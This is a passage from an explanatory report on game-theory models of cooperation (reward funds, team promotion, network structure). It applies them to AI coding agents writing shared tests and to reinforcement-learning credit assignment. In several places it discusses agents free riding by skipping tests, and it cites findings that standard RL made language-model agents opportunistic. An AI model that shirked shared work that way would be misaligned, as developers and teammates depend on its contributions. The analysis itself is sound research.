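where z is the share of cooperators. The term z^(n−1) is the chance that a defector's group-mates are all cooperators, which would cost the defector its reward. The term (1 − z)^(n−1) is the chance that a cooperator is alone among defectors. Cooperators spread only if z is above the value at which the whole expression equals zero. For groups of ten and r1 = 1.8, that value satisfies

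z⁹ − (1 − z)⁹ = 0.82/(r2 − 1).

At r2 = 2, cooperators must start above about 98 percent of the population, and at r2 = 3.8 above about 87 percent. These figures are high because a mixed group of ten nearly always has at least two players of each type. Both funds then pay the same, and defectors stay ahead by the 0.82 they saved in the first game. The reward favours cooperators only when a defector is alone, and at r2 = 3.8 defectors must be alone about 29 percent of the time to lose their lead. A larger r2 lowers the required share of cooperators, but it always stays above half. Smaller groups also lower it, because players are more often alone. In groups of four, with the same r1 and r2 = 3.8, cooperators would need to start above about 63 percent.

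### Why the same inequality gives opposite results

Rare cooperators can invade in Salahshour's model because a lone player benefits from its own contribution and because the defectors' game is empty. The table shows what happens to a lone full cooperator among first-game defectors when either condition changes. Groups again have ten players, with r1 = 1.8 and r2 = 3.8.

| Do defectors fund their own pool? | Does a lone player get the second-stage benefit? | Lone cooperator's advantage over defectors |
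|---|---|---|
| No (Salahshour) | Yes | 1.98 |
| No | No | −0.82 |
| Yes | Yes | −0.82 |
| Yes (dos Santos and Peña) | No | −3.62 |

Rewarding lone players would not sustain cooperation in the model of dos Santos and Peña. Every player would gain r2 − 1 regardless of type, so defectors' payoff would always be 0.82 higher than cooperators'. Defectors would take over even a population made up entirely of cooperators.

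In Salahshour's model, free riding leaves defectors with little or nothing to share by the time cooperators are rare. When most players defect in the first game, the defectors' groups are large, so D1D2 players earn more than D1C2 players and replace them. Dos Santos and Peña rule out this free riding, since every player contributes to the fund for its type. A population of defectors therefore keeps its full reward and can resist cooperators.

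The same rule protects cooperators once they are common, because full cooperation is stable when there are no entry-seekers to invade it. The model therefore has two stable states. Free riding in the second stage harms cooperators when they are numerous and helps them when they are rare. Dos Santos and Peña acknowledge that they excluded this free riding by design, and that reward funds are vulnerable to it even when defectors have no fund of their own.

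Defectors might not keep such a fund going if they had a choice. *Reputation effects drive the joint evolution of cooperation and social rewarding* studies individuals who can reward cooperators, defectors, everyone or no one. Rewards for cooperators evolve when players can learn how others give rewards, or when similar players tend to meet. Rewards for defectors are usually at a disadvantage. The model covers rewards from one individual to another, so it is only indirect evidence about shared funds, but it suggests that a defectors' fund to which everyone always contributes is a strong assumption. For AI agents, however, a developer could make that assumption true by giving the agents that defected a task with a guaranteed return.

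An earlier paper, dos Santos (2015), *The evolution of anti-social rewarding and its countermeasures in public goods games*, did include players who withhold payments to the reward fund, along with sanctions against them. Cooperation still broke down when defectors had their own reward fund. It survived only if groups of defectors did worse than groups of cooperators. This could be because cooperators were better at rewarding one another, or because the amount available for rewards depended on how much public good the group had produced.

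Cooperators can need a much smaller share of the population at the start if their fund has a higher multiplier than the defectors' fund. If the cooperators' fund in the model of dos Santos and Peña keeps its multiplier of 3.8 but the defectors' multiplier falls to 2, the share needed drops from 87 percent to about 11 percent, by the model's payoffs. If the defectors' fund returns only what they put in, the share needed is 3.8 percent, the same as in the reward dilemma when the second game needs at least two entrants. Cooperation still cannot spread from just one cooperator, who would get no reward alone.

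### Interacting with neighbours

All these results assume that groups form at random. Szolnoki and Perc agree that in such populations, rewards for both types help cooperators only if cooperators start in the majority. They reach a more hopeful conclusion for players on a square grid, where each player interacts with its four nearest neighbours in overlapping groups of five. Players tend to copy neighbours who earn more, though they sometimes copy one who earns less.

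Without rewards, cooperators on the grid survive if r1 is above about 3.74. In a randomly mixed population, they would need r1 above 5, the group size. Adding equal reward funds for cooperators and defectors lowers the required r1 further. At r1 = 3.5, raising r2 alone can turn a population of defectors into one of cooperators. At r1 = 3.8, cooperators survive only in small clusters without rewards, but they form larger clusters at r2 = 1.3 and take over the grid at r2 = 2.

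Players must gather with others of their type to collect a reward. Cooperators who gather also benefit from one another's contributions to the public good, while defectors who gather have few cooperators nearby to exploit. If defectors spread out among cooperators, they lose their rewards. Stronger rewards therefore keep the border between the two types intact, and cooperators advance along it.

Szolnoki and Perc then replaced some of the links between neighbours with random ones. This made it easier for defectors to collect rewards and exploit cooperators at the same time, so cooperators needed a higher r1. Even when every link was random, the r1 they needed was below 5. With up to half the links random, cooperators still did better with rewards than they did on the original grid without rewards.

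Dos Santos and Peña replied that this result depends on the particular model and on how many cooperators there are at the start. They summarised spatial structure in one number, κ, called scaled relatedness. It measures how closely related interacting players are, after allowing for the fact that relatives also compete with one another. Random mixing in a large population gives a κ of 0, and a large square grid gives about 0.25 under their rules for reproduction. Rare cooperators can invade a population of defectors only if

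κ > (n·r2 − r1)/((n − 1)r1).

Higher rewards raise this requirement. In groups of five with r1 = 3.5, cooperators need a κ of 0.11 when there are no rewards, but 0.46 at r2 = 2. By this calculation, they could invade a grid without rewards but not one with these rewards. In the example with groups of ten, where r1 = 1.8 and r2 = 3.8, cooperators need a κ of 2.2. Since κ does not normally exceed 1, spatial structure could not help rare cooperators there.

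A grid structure can even hinder cooperation when cooperators are common. With groups of five, r1 = 1.1 and r2 = 8, a population needs an initial probability of cooperating of about 61 percent under random mixing and 63 percent on a grid. Suppose a group contains one defector and another member switches to defection. The public good shrinks slightly, but the first defector is no longer the only one and collects a large reward, so a player's defection can benefit its neighbours overall. But when r1 and r2 are both 4.5, the grid lowers the required probability from 53 to 25 percent. Simulations of 400 individuals agreed with these calculations.

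The two studies are partly compatible. Szolnoki and Perc began most runs with an equal mix of four strategies, so a quarter of the players were already cooperators who reward one another. Dos Santos and Peña followed single mutants whose probability of cooperating differed only slightly from everyone else's. They also assumed that payoff differences affect reproduction weakly, while Szolnoki and Perc assumed a strong effect. Larger rewards can therefore help a substantial group of cooperators spread through a structured population, yet make it harder for the first few to appear. Neither study allowed free riding on the reward funds.

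### Choosing the alternative task

For AI agents, the models suggest that the effect of an alternative task depends on its value and on whether that value depends on the agents' own contributions. Suppose the coding agents that wrote no tests get solo jobs, each with a guaranteed net value of a. A lone test-writer would come out ahead only if r2 − 1 exceeded 0.82 + a. At r2 = 3.8, an alternative worth 1.98 would cancel the incentive to write tests. The developer could still give the agents that wrote no tests useful work, provided it was worth less than 1.98 to them.

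Salahshour's second scenario applies if the alternative is a shared task that produces nothing unless its members contribute, such as tuning a separate pool of processors, which the agents that wrote no tests might do. The developer then has to decide which stage matters more. At r1 = 2.8 and r2 = 5.6, about nine in ten agents would contribute to a second task, but only 44 percent would write tests. Making both pools more valuable would reduce test-writing further. If the test suite is the main concern, a moderate r2 would be better.

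This benefit of competition would disappear if the developer always filled both teams to ten members. Free riding would then be the better choice for any r2 below 10, as in the reward dilemma, and there would be no cooperative team to compete with.

The results of dos Santos and Peña are the better guide if the alternative gives a reliable payoff to every member of any team of two or more. This could happen if the developer gave each team a fixed bonus per member. With equal bonuses, the reward would support test-writing only if nearly all the agents already wrote tests. The developer could start the population with agents trained to write tests, use smaller groups or lower the payoff from the alternative. Following dos Santos, the developer could also make the bonuses depend on the tests the original group produced, so that groups with many defectors had less to share.

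## What changes if the whole group moves to the next game together?

Salahshour's gate sorts individuals, so a free rider in the first game stays behind while its group-mates go on. Many AI setups would instead promote or demote a whole team. For example, a developer who can see only the quality of a joint release has to give all ten coding agents a better or a worse project next time. *Evolution of cooperation in stochastic games* (Hilbe, Simsa and colleagues, 2018) studies rules of this kind. A stochastic game is a repeated game in which the players' actions, sometimes together with chance, determine which game they all play next. One of the paper's examples is a company that gives better tasks to teams that have been more productive. Cooperation can survive under such a rule, but only if the players meet again, and one defection can hurt the innocent members of a team more than it hurts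 the defector.

### Two games and a rule for moving between them

In the two-player version, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by c and raises the other player's by b1 in game 1 or by a smaller b2 in game 2. Both b1 and b2 exceed c, so two cooperators do better than two defectors, but in any single round a player earns more by defecting. If both players cooperate, they play game 1 in the next round. If either defects, they play game 2. The pair plays many rounds, and each player's overall payoff is its average per round.

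Players use memory-one strategies, which choose the next move based on the current game and both players' moves in the previous round. Under this rule the previous moves already reveal the current game, so a strategy needs only four instructions, one for each combination of moves. That makes 16 possible strategies. Once in a thousand moves, a player does the opposite of what its strategy prescribes.

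Strategies spread by imitation in a population of 100. A randomly chosen player compares its payoff πL with another player's payoff πR and copies that player's strategy with probability 1/(1 + e^(−β(πR − πL))), where β sets how strongly the payoff difference affects copying. At β = 1, a player has about a 69 percent chance of copying someone who earns 0.8 more and a 50 percent chance of copying someone who earns the same. Occasionally a player tries a random strategy instead.

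In the main two-player simulation, with c = 1, b1 = 2 and b2 = 1.2, populations soon cooperated almost all the time. When players stayed in only game 1 or only game 2 throughout, they mostly defected. Hilbe and colleagues found the same contrast in a four-player public goods game with enhancement factors of 1.6 and 1.2.

### Win-stay, lose-shift

Cooperation in these simulations depends on a strategy called win-stay, lose-shift. A player using it cooperates if both players made the same move in the previous round, and otherwise defects. After a lone defection, both players defect in the next round and then go back to cooperating. The table shows what a single defection earns against this strategy when c = 1, b1 = 1.8 and b2 = 1.2.

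| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep cooperating in game 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| Defect once, always in game 1 | 1.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 2.6 |
| Defect once, with demotion to game 2 | 1.8 | 0 | 0.2 | 2.0 |

If the game never changes, defecting once brings a gain of 0.2. With demotion it brings a loss of 0.4, because the players resume cooperation in the poorer game and need a round there to earn their way back. Defecting does not pay as long as 3(b1 − c) is at least b1 + (b2 − c), which simplifies to

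2b1 − b2 ≥ 2c.

In a fixed game the two benefits are equal, and the condition becomes b ≥ 2c. Both 1.8 and 1.2 are below 2, so neither game could sustain this strategy on its own, but 2b1 − b2 is 2.4, which meets the condition. Lowering b2 raises this value, so making game 2 worse makes cooperation easier to sustain. When b2 is 1.2, the strategy needs the demotion rule if b1 is at least 1.6 but below 2. From 2 upward, repeated play of game 1 is enough.

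The condition covers when cooperation lasts, but not how it starts. In a variant with b1 = 1.9 and b2 = 1.4, Hilbe and colleagues introduced random new strategies one at a time. A population of permanent defectors withstood about 200 of them before one took over, while a population using win-stay, lose-shift withstood about 930. The strategies that displaced defectors typically copied the partner's last move. Cooperation thus starts partly by luck, helped by players who reciprocate, and then lasts longer than defection.

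### Which promotion rules work

With two players and two games, eight deterministic rules can decide which game comes next, because each of three outcomes (both players cooperate, one does, or neither does) can lead to either game. Hilbe and colleagues simulated all eight. Players spent most of their time in game 1 under six of the rules, but they cooperated often under only two. Both of those rules lead to game 1 after mutual cooperation and to game 2 after mutual defection.

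The general condition for win-stay, lose-shift shows why. Let q2 be the probability of playing game 1 after mutual cooperation, and q0 the probability after mutual defection. The strategy is stable if

(2q2 − q0)b1 + (1 − 2q2 + q0)b2 ≥ 2c.

| Game after mutual cooperation | Game after mutual defection | Left side at b1 = 1.8, b2 = 1.2 (must reach 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.8 |
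| 2 | 2 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.6 |

If mutual defection leads to game 1, defectors reach the better game without cooperating. The condition does not depend on which game follows a lone defection, because both players then defect for a round and earn nothing in either game. In groups of four, however, cooperation was most common when a single defection was enough to move everyone to the poorer game.

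Hilbe and colleagues compared fast and slow demotion in groups of four players, using five games, one for each possible number of contributors in the previous round. Contributing cost 1.

| Demotion | Enhancement factor after 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 contributors | Cooperation rate | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 1.6, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 90% | 0.537 |
| Gradual | 1.6, 1.45, 1.3, 1.15, 1 | 77% | 0.459 |
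| Delayed | 1.6, 1.6, 1.6, 1.6, 1 | 68% | 0.401 |
| None | 1.6, 1.6, 1.6, 1.6, 1.6 | 15% | 0.089 |

The groups with the most generous set of games cooperated least and earned about a sixth as much as those with the harshest set. When every game is good, defectors never lose access to a good one. By the same three-round arithmetic, a lone defection then earns 1.8, the same as continued cooperation, so players have no incentive to stick to win-stay, lose-shift.

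Hilbe and colleagues attribute the advantage of immediate demotion to the incentive in the most valuable game, where any defection leads straight to the lowest payoffs. A group made up entirely of win-stay, lose-shift players contributes only after a unanimous round, when the factor is the same under all three kinds of demotion. The speed of demotion therefore affects payoffs mainly when some players keep contributing after others have defected. With delayed demotion, free riders exploit those players at a factor of 1.6, whereas with immediate demotion the factor has already fallen to 1.

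The ranking also held in a two-player version with a milder penalty, where the benefit fell from 1.8 to 1.4 in the worst game. Cooperation rates were 63 percent with immediate demotion, 57 percent with gradual, 53 percent with delayed and 45 percent with none.

A slow return to game 1 can also help. In one variant, mutual cooperation in game 2 led back to game 1 only with some probability, and players earned the most when that probability was neither very low nor 1. A slower return makes defection less profitable, but it also lowers everyone's payoffs for longer after an accidental defection.

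### Why one meeting is not enough

Cooperation fails in this setting if players do not meet repeatedly. Hilbe and colleagues show this with a population in which each player always cooperates or always defects, and in which everyone shares the same changing environment. With the payoffs of the two-player game, replicator dynamics give

dx/dt = −cx(1 − x),

where x is the share of cooperators. Neither b1 nor b2 appears in the equation. A better game benefits defectors as much as cooperators, who remain c behind at every moment and die out.

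In Salahshour's model, contributions survive even when players meet only once, because only contributors get to play the second game and its value gives them an advantage. If the whole group moves on together, everyone gets that value, so it no longer favours contributors.

Making each team's promotion depend on its own members' contributions solves only part of the problem. Suppose ten agents go on to a second public goods game only if all ten contributed to the first, and disband after the second. The second game would always have ten players, so free riders would take it over and promotion would soon be worthless. A guaranteed prize of 2.8 per member would avoid this, but a contributor gets it only if all nine team-mates contribute too. With r1 = 1.8, contributing would give a higher payoff on average than free riding only if contributors already made up about 87 percent of the population,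 the same share as with dos Santos and Peña's equal reward funds. A lone contributor among defectors would lose 0.82 by contributing and get no prize.

### When each pair has its own game

Cooperation can also evolve among players who do not respond to past rounds. *Evolutionary Dynamics with Game Transitions* (Su, McAvoy and colleagues, 2019) places players on a network where each has k neighbours and plays a separate game with each of them. Players always cooperate or always defect. A pair plays game 1 after mutual cooperation and game 2 after anything else, so a defector worsens the game only for itself and that neighbour. From time to time a random player dies, and its neighbours compete to fill its place with their offspring.

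If the game never changes, selection favours cooperation when b/c exceeds k. By "favours", Su and colleagues mean that a lone cooperator is more likely to take over a population of defectors than a lone defector is to take over a population of cooperators. With the two games, the condition becomes

b1/c > k − ((k − 1)/2) × (b1 − b2)/c.

When each player has k = 100 neighbours and the difference between the benefits b1 and b2 equals the cost of cooperating, the required ratio falls from 100 to 50.5. The change of game works like a bonus for pairs of cooperators. At k = 100 this bonus is about 98 percent of the difference between b1 and b2, so in this case it nearly equals the cost of cooperating. The result assumes that payoffs affect reproduction only slightly and that the population is much larger than k.

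The outcomes that matter most differ from those in Hilbe's model. On the network, the game that follows a lone defection matters a great deal, because a cooperator keeps helping a defecting neighbour and the value of their game determines how much the defector takes. The game that follows mutual defection hardly matters, since two defectors give each other nothing in either game.

The rule depends on how players copy one another. If they compare themselves with a random neighbour, cooperation has no advantage in a fixed game, but when the game can change, selection favours cooperation whenever b1 − b2 exceeds 2c, however many neighbours they have. *Evolutionary games on networks with negative edge-based environmental feedback* (2026) reviews further models in which cooperation does well when players have fewer than a certain number of neighbours and oscillates when they have more.

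### When the same rule hurts

In all of these network results, a cooperator gets none of the benefit it produces. In *Effects of Stochastic Games on Evolutionary Dynamics in Structured Populations*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) applied the same promotion rule to other games and found that it can work against cooperation. They calculated how large b1/c must be for a lone cooperator to be more likely to take over than it would be by luck alone. On one family of networks, the rule lowered this threshold from 8.0 to 5.6 when cooperators helped only their partners. It raised the threshold from 1.13 to 1.52 in the snowdrift game, where both players get the full benefit if either does the work, and split the work if both cooperate. It also raised the threshold in a two-player public goods game.

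The payoffs suggest a reason. When a cooperator helps only its partner, demotion after a lone defection reduces the defector's payoff and leaves the cooperator's unchanged. In the snowdrift and public goods games, a cooperator shares in the benefit, so demotion reduces its payoff too. In these games, demotion protects cooperators who are already common, because a defector among them gets less, but it makes it harder for the first few cooperators to spread. In the snowdrift game, the two effects can cancel out. When Zhang and colleagues compared a lone cooperator's chances with a lone defector's on networks where everyone has the same number of neighbours, the rule made no difference.

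A shared test suite is a public good of this kind, to which team members contribute by writing tests. If a developer demotes a team of ten from a project with a factor of 1.8 to one with a factor of 1.2, a contributor's own return per unit falls from 0.18 to 0.12, so the net loss on each unit contributed rises from 0.82 to 0.88. Hilbe and colleagues nevertheless found that demotion greatly increased cooperation in public goods games. Their players could respond to the previous round, while Zhang and colleagues' players always made the same move.

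Zhang and colleagues also tested a rule that makes cooperators give up less of their payoff after mutual cooperation and more after any other outcome. The rule hindered cooperation even in the game where cooperators help only their partners, because only cooperators bear the penalty.

### Knowing which game is on

Under some rules, players cannot tell from the previous moves which game they are in. Suppose any defection in game 1 leads to game 2, which lasts one round whatever the players do there. Let c = 1, b1 = 1.8 and b2 = 1.3. Players who cannot tell the games apart can use only the ordinary form of win-stay, lose-shift. Against this strategy, a defector earns 1.8 in the first round and 0 in the second, after which full cooperation resumes in game 1. The total of 1.8 is more than the 1.6 a player would earn by cooperating in both rounds.

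Players who know which game they are in can take longer to resume cooperation. They keep defecting when they first return to game 1 and cooperate again only in the next round of game 2. This strategy is stable if 2b1 − b2 ≥ 2c, and here the left side is 2.3. In simulations, informed populations learned to cooperate, while uninformed ones mostly defected.

Information about which game is being played can also reduce cooperation. If players leave game 2 only when at least one of them cooperates there, ordinary win-stay, lose-shift is stable under the same condition, and uninformed populations cooperate slightly more than informed ones. Informed players can use many small variations on the strategy. These spread by chance because they rarely behave differently from it, and some of them allow defectors to invade. Such cases are uncommon. Of the 64 deterministic rules for two players and two games,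 information makes no difference under 21 and increases cooperation under most of the rest. A developer would therefore usually do better to tell a team which level of task it is on.

### What to expect from promoting AI teams

In the models, the outcome for a team of AI agents depends heavily on how the other members respond to a defection. Suppose ten coding agents write tests round after round, and the developer can move the team to a project with a factor of only 1.2. The table gives the factor the better project needs for no agent to gain by skipping its tests once. These values apply if agents value later rounds as much as the current one and the team returns to the better project after a round in which every agent contributes.

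| Developer's response to a defection | Team-mates' response | Factor needed in the better project |
|---|---|---|
| None | Keep contributing | 10 |
| Demotes the team with a probability equal to the share of defectors | Keep contributing | 5.6 |
| Always demotes the team | Keep contributing | 2.08 |
| None | Withhold for one round | 1.82 |
| Always demotes the team | Withhold for one round | 1.54 |

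The 5.6 figure comes from a condition in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, which covers reinforcement-learning agents. Under its rule, one defector in a team of ten causes a demotion only one time in ten, so each agent's influence shrinks as the team grows. With factors of 2.8 and 1.2, the condition allows stable cooperation in groups of up to four. In simulations, cooperation emerged in groups of three and became less common in larger groups. The other figures follow from the payoffs, and nobody appears to have tested them on AI teams.

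Strict demotion also punishes the agents who contributed, and can punish them more than the defector. With factors of 1.8 and 1.2 and team-mates who all use win-stay, lose-shift, a lone defector earns 1.82 instead of 2.4 over the three rounds that start with its defection, a loss of 0.58. Each of the nine others earns 0.82, a loss of 1.58. Accidents have the same effect as deliberate defections. If each of the ten agents fails to contribute by mistake 1 percent of the time, about one in ten rounds in which they all mean to contribute will end in a demotion. At 5 percent, about four in ten will. Smaller teams would suffer fewer demotions, and a developer who can see who contributed could avoid the problem by gating individuals.

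A lone contributor also cannot start cooperation under team promotion, so the developer would probably have to begin with some agents that already contribute or reciprocate. The selection method could then undo the effect of team promotion. In every round, a defector scores 1 more than each contributor on its team, whichever project the team is on, so a developer who copied the best scorer in each team after every round would be copying defectors. Comparing whole teams over many rounds would favour the teams that stayed in the better project.

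## Does an AI system in training gain anything from being given a better task later?

In the evolutionary models, players benefit automatically from reaching a better game. In Salahshour's model, for example, players collect payoffs from both games and reproduce in proportion to the total, so a gain of 2.8 in the second game outweighs a loss of 0.82 in the first. An AI system in training has such a total only if its learning algorithm computes one. If the algorithm scores each task separately, getting a better task later does not reinforce the behaviour that earned it.

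Credit assignment is the problem of deciding which actions deserve credit for a reward. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) describes it as the main bottleneck in reinforcement learning for language models, and one that gets worse as tasks get longer. A model might also work out how training will respond to its choices, but that is separate from how the algorithm adds up rewards.

### Discounting raises the entry threshold

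A learning algorithm can count later training reward in full, in part or not at all. The discount factor γ is the weight it gives to a reward that arrives one step later. Suppose the two public goods games are consecutive steps. A lone full cooperator among defectors loses c(1 − r1/g) in the first game and gains c(r2 − 1) in the second, and the algorithm multiplies the second amount by γ. Training favours contributing if γ(r2 − 1) is greater than 1 − r1/g, which gives

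r2 > 1 + (1 − r1/g)/γ.

This is derived from Salahshour's payoffs, and nobody appears to have tested it. At γ = 1, it reduces to the original entry threshold. The table uses r1 = 1.8, groups of ten and a contribution cost of 1.

| γ | r2 must exceed | Lone full cooperator's discounted gain at r2 = 3.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.82 | 1.98 |
| 0.6 | 2.37 | 0.86 |
| 0.5 | 2.64 | 0.58 |
| 0.4 | 3.05 | 0.30 |
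| 0.1 | 9.20 | −0.54 |
| 0 | No value is enough | −0.82 |

At r2 = 3.8, γ must be above about 0.29. If γ is below about 0.09, r2 would have to exceed 10, the group size, and the second game would no longer be a dilemma. A learner that short-sighted would respond only to a dependable prize.

Delay has the same effect as a low γ. If the second game comes d steps after the first, γ^d replaces γ in the formula. At γ = 0.6, the threshold for r2 is 2.37 after one step, 7.33 after four and 11.5 after five. The threshold therefore depends heavily on what the developer counts as a step. If a step is a whole task, γ = 0.99 hardly reduces the library's value. But if a step is one tool call and the coding agents make 300 calls between writing tests and benefiting from the library, the library counts for only about 5 percent of its value, and r2 would have to exceed 17.7.

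Discounting also favours cooperation in one way. It makes entry less attractive to free riders, but it doesn't change an entrant's choice within the second game, because both options there pay off at the same time. At r2 = 3.8, about 38 percent of players would still enter at the balance point. At γ = 0.5, 59 percent of entrants would have to contribute to make entry worthwhile, compared with 29 percent without discounting. The average player's actual gain would rise from 0.61 to 0.92. Moderate short-sightedness would make cooperation harder to start but would leave fewer free riders at the balance point. This assumes that strategies spread according to their discounted payoffs. A population can also circle the balance point without settling there.

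### Comparing answers to the same prompt

Under GRPO, an algorithm that compares a model's answers to the same prompt with one another, a later reward can have no effect on training. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO, calls an answer's normalised score its advantage. *ProCAP* (2026) describes the same procedure for agents that act over many turns, with whole episodes in place of answers. The episodes are independent attempts at one task, and every word an agent generates in an episode gets the same advantage.

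Suppose a developer samples four episodes from one of the coding agents, each time with nine partners who write no tests. In two episodes the agent writes tests, and in the other two it doesn't. When it writes tests, it enters the library project alone and contributes there. With r1 = 1.8 and r2 = 3.8, the scores before division by the standard deviation are as follows.

| What the score counts | Score with tests | Score without tests | Group average | Test-writing relative to average |
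|---|---|---|---|---|
| First task only | −0.82 | 0 | −0.41 | −0.41 |
| Both tasks | 1.98 | 0 | 0.99 | +0.99 |

Dividing by the standard deviation turns these differences into −1 and +1. When the score covers only the first task, training makes the agent less likely to write tests, however much the library is worth. This too is a derivation, but its direction agrees with a finding from other social dilemmas. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) found in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* that standard reinforcement learning made language-model agents opportunistic, even though they had started with cooperative tendencies.

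When the algorithm scores the second task separately, the library's value gives no advantage to the earlier behaviour that made the task richer. The second task has its own prompt, and the algorithm compares answers to that prompt only with one another. If four sampled answers all contribute alone, each scores 2.8, so the average is 2.8 and all four advantages are zero. Raising r2 to 8.8 would raise every score and the average to 7.8, and the advantages would still be zero. If two answers contribute and two free ride, the contributors score 1.4 above the average and the free riders 1.4 below it. The agent then learns to contribute to the library, but the comparison has no effect on whether it writes tests.

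Pooling the scores from both tasks into one group would not solve the problem. In the four-episode example, the pooled average is 0.66, so writing tests falls 1.48 below it and writing none only 0.66 below. The algorithm has to add the later score to the credit for the earlier action. *DeepSeekMath* includes a variant that does this within a single answer. It scores each step, normalises the scores, and credits each step with its own score plus those of all later steps. With the numbers above, writing tests would get about +0.43 and writing none about −0.43.

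### When few episodes cooperate

Putting both tasks in one episode and scoring the total restores the incentive, but the algorithm then rewards or penalises the episode as a whole. *ProCAP* points out that this penalises useful turns in failed episodes and rewards harmful turns in successful ones. For example, an entry-seeker that ends up alone in the library scores −0.82, and the algorithm discourages its test-writing as much as its later free riding.

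The training signal can still favor writing tests on average. Suppose one of four episodes contributes to both tasks, one writes tests and then free rides, and two do neither. Their scores are 1.98, −0.82, 0 and 0, with an average of 0.29. The first episode is 1.69 above the average and the second is 1.11 below it, so training reinforces test-writing more than it discourages it.

Dividing by the standard deviation can upset this balance when test-writers are rare. *DeepSeekMath* used a group size of 64. If only one of 64 episodes writes tests, its advantage is about +7.9 if it goes on to contribute and about −7.9 if it goes on to free ride. The division makes a gain of 1.98 and a loss of 0.82 count equally. Test-writing then becomes more likely only if more than half of the test-writers also contribute to the library, whereas 29 percent is enough without the division. The same updates discourage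 free riding in the library, so an agent that starts out contributing about half the time could soon pass the higher threshold.

For similar reasons, a more valuable second task adds little once contributing yields a net gain. In the four-episode example without entry-seekers, test-writing gets an advantage of +1 whether the combined gain is 1.98 or 0.01. In Salahshour's model, by contrast, a larger gain means faster growth. The value of the second task still matters in practice, mainly because random variation in real scores would hide a gain as small as 0.01.

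GRPO can also fail to reinforce rare test-writing, because it needs differences within a group to learn from. If an agent writes tests 1 percent of the time, only about 4 percent of groups of four will include an episode with tests, compared with about 47 percent of groups of 64. The other groups contain no evidence that the library exists. Some developers discard uniform groups. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), for example, uses a variant of GRPO that keeps only groups with at least one correct and one incorrect answer. This saves computation but does not add test-writing to groups that lack it.

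### Evidence from longer training episodes

How much current methods count later reward depends mostly on where an episode ends. According to *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026), γ is typically 1 when developers train agents on automatically checked results, with the whole reward at the end of the episode. Two tasks inside one such episode would therefore have the undiscounted threshold of 1.82. By contrast, *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) explains that ordinary reinforcement learning samples the episodes for a task independently, so nothing an agent does in one affects its reward in the next.

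Some newer methods connect successive attempts and show that a language model can learn to give up some early reward for more later. In *Kevin*, Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write fast programs for graphics processors, with each attempt building on the previous ones. Scoring each attempt alone failed to reward weak early programs that led to good ones. Giving every attempt the best score in its sequence ignored what each had contributed. The team settled on adding each attempt's own score to the later scores, discounted by γ = 0.4 per step. With eight attempts per sequence and 16 parallel sequences, the resulting model's best programs ran on average at 1.10 times the speed of the standard implementation, compared with 0.85 times for a model trained on single attempts. With only one attempt, however, the single-attempt model did slightly better.

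Jiang and colleagues found a similar trade-off. They gave a model up to three attempts at the same task, with a written reflection after each failure, and weighted reward from the next attempt by 0.6. The table compares its success rates with those of the strongest ordinary method they tested.

| Task | Training | First attempt | Within three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minesweeper | Ordinary | 52.0% | 55.1% |
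| Minesweeper | Across attempts | 44.1% | 74.4% |
| Online shopping | Ordinary | 73.4% | 75.2% |
| Online shopping | Across attempts | 67.8% | 89.1% |
| Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle) | Ordinary | 41.6% | 44.1% |
| Sokoban | Across attempts | 42.4% | 55.9% |

In two of the three tasks, the model trained across attempts did worse at first and much better later. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to exploration in the early attempts. Part of the difference could come from the reflections, which the ordinary method did not train. A higher γ wasn't always better. Values around 0.6 worked best for Sokoban and shopping, and 0.9 for Minesweeper.

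These experiments support the first step in the argument, that credit across attempts can make an early sacrifice worthwhile for a language model. However, the sacrifice produced information or a better draft, and no other agent could free ride on it. Failed attempts also led to another attempt at the same task, so the agents did not have to earn access to a later task.

The exact way in which an algorithm connects attempts can change the threshold. *MAGE* (2026) describes a method that scores each attempt by its improvement over the previous one. Applied to a reward dilemma, this would give a lone full cooperator −0.82 for the first task and an improvement of 3.62 for the second. The entry threshold would become

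r2 > 1 + (1 − r1/g)(1 − γ)/γ.

At γ = 0.5 it would be 1.82 instead of 2.64, because the reward lost in qualifying also lowers the baseline for the next score. At γ = 1 the loss would cancel out, and an agent would give up any amount of reward to enter a second game with r2 above 1. A developer who wanted to reward learning could therefore encourage wasteful entry requirements.

Wu, Wang and Yao (2026), in *Agentic In-Context Learning*, tested the effect of the scoring rule more directly. Their models had to guess a hidden target and could first pay for tools that gave clues. The task was simple enough for the researchers to calculate the best possible policy. Models trained on the final outcome made different decisions from models trained on step-by-step rewards. When the researchers changed the step-by-step rewards to rank actions more as the outcome did, the models' decisions shifted accordingly.

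Wu and colleagues also proved that every policy that is best under step-by-step scores is also best for the final outcome only if the scores never favour an action that the outcome doesn't. At r2 = 3.8, scoring only the first task breaks this condition for a lone entrant, because the first task's score is higher for writing no tests, while the total is higher for writing them.

### When short-sighted learners cooperate anyway

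Setting the discount factor γ to 0 does not always remove the effect of later rewards. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) showed this with an agent that plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous action. The agent's reward depends on both actions, but it cannot see the previous one.

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
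|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the agent's current reward by 0.5 and raises its next reward by 1. The agent should therefore cooperate if γ, the weight it gives the next reward, is above 0.5, and defect if γ = 0. Krueger and colleagues first used REINFORCE, a basic algorithm that adjusts the probability of each action according to the reward that followed. With γ = 0, it learned to defect almost every time.

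The researchers then added population-based training. They ran 10, 100 or 1,000 learners in parallel, each in its own copy of the game. At regular intervals, the training program replaced the worst-scoring 20 percent with copies of the best-scoring 20 percent and randomly changed the learning rates. Each learner still used γ = 0 and the rewards were unchanged, but large populations with short intervals often learned to cooperate. Krueger and colleagues expected both population size and interval length to matter, because shorter intervals mean more rounds of selection and larger populations are more likely to include an unusually cooperative learner to copy.

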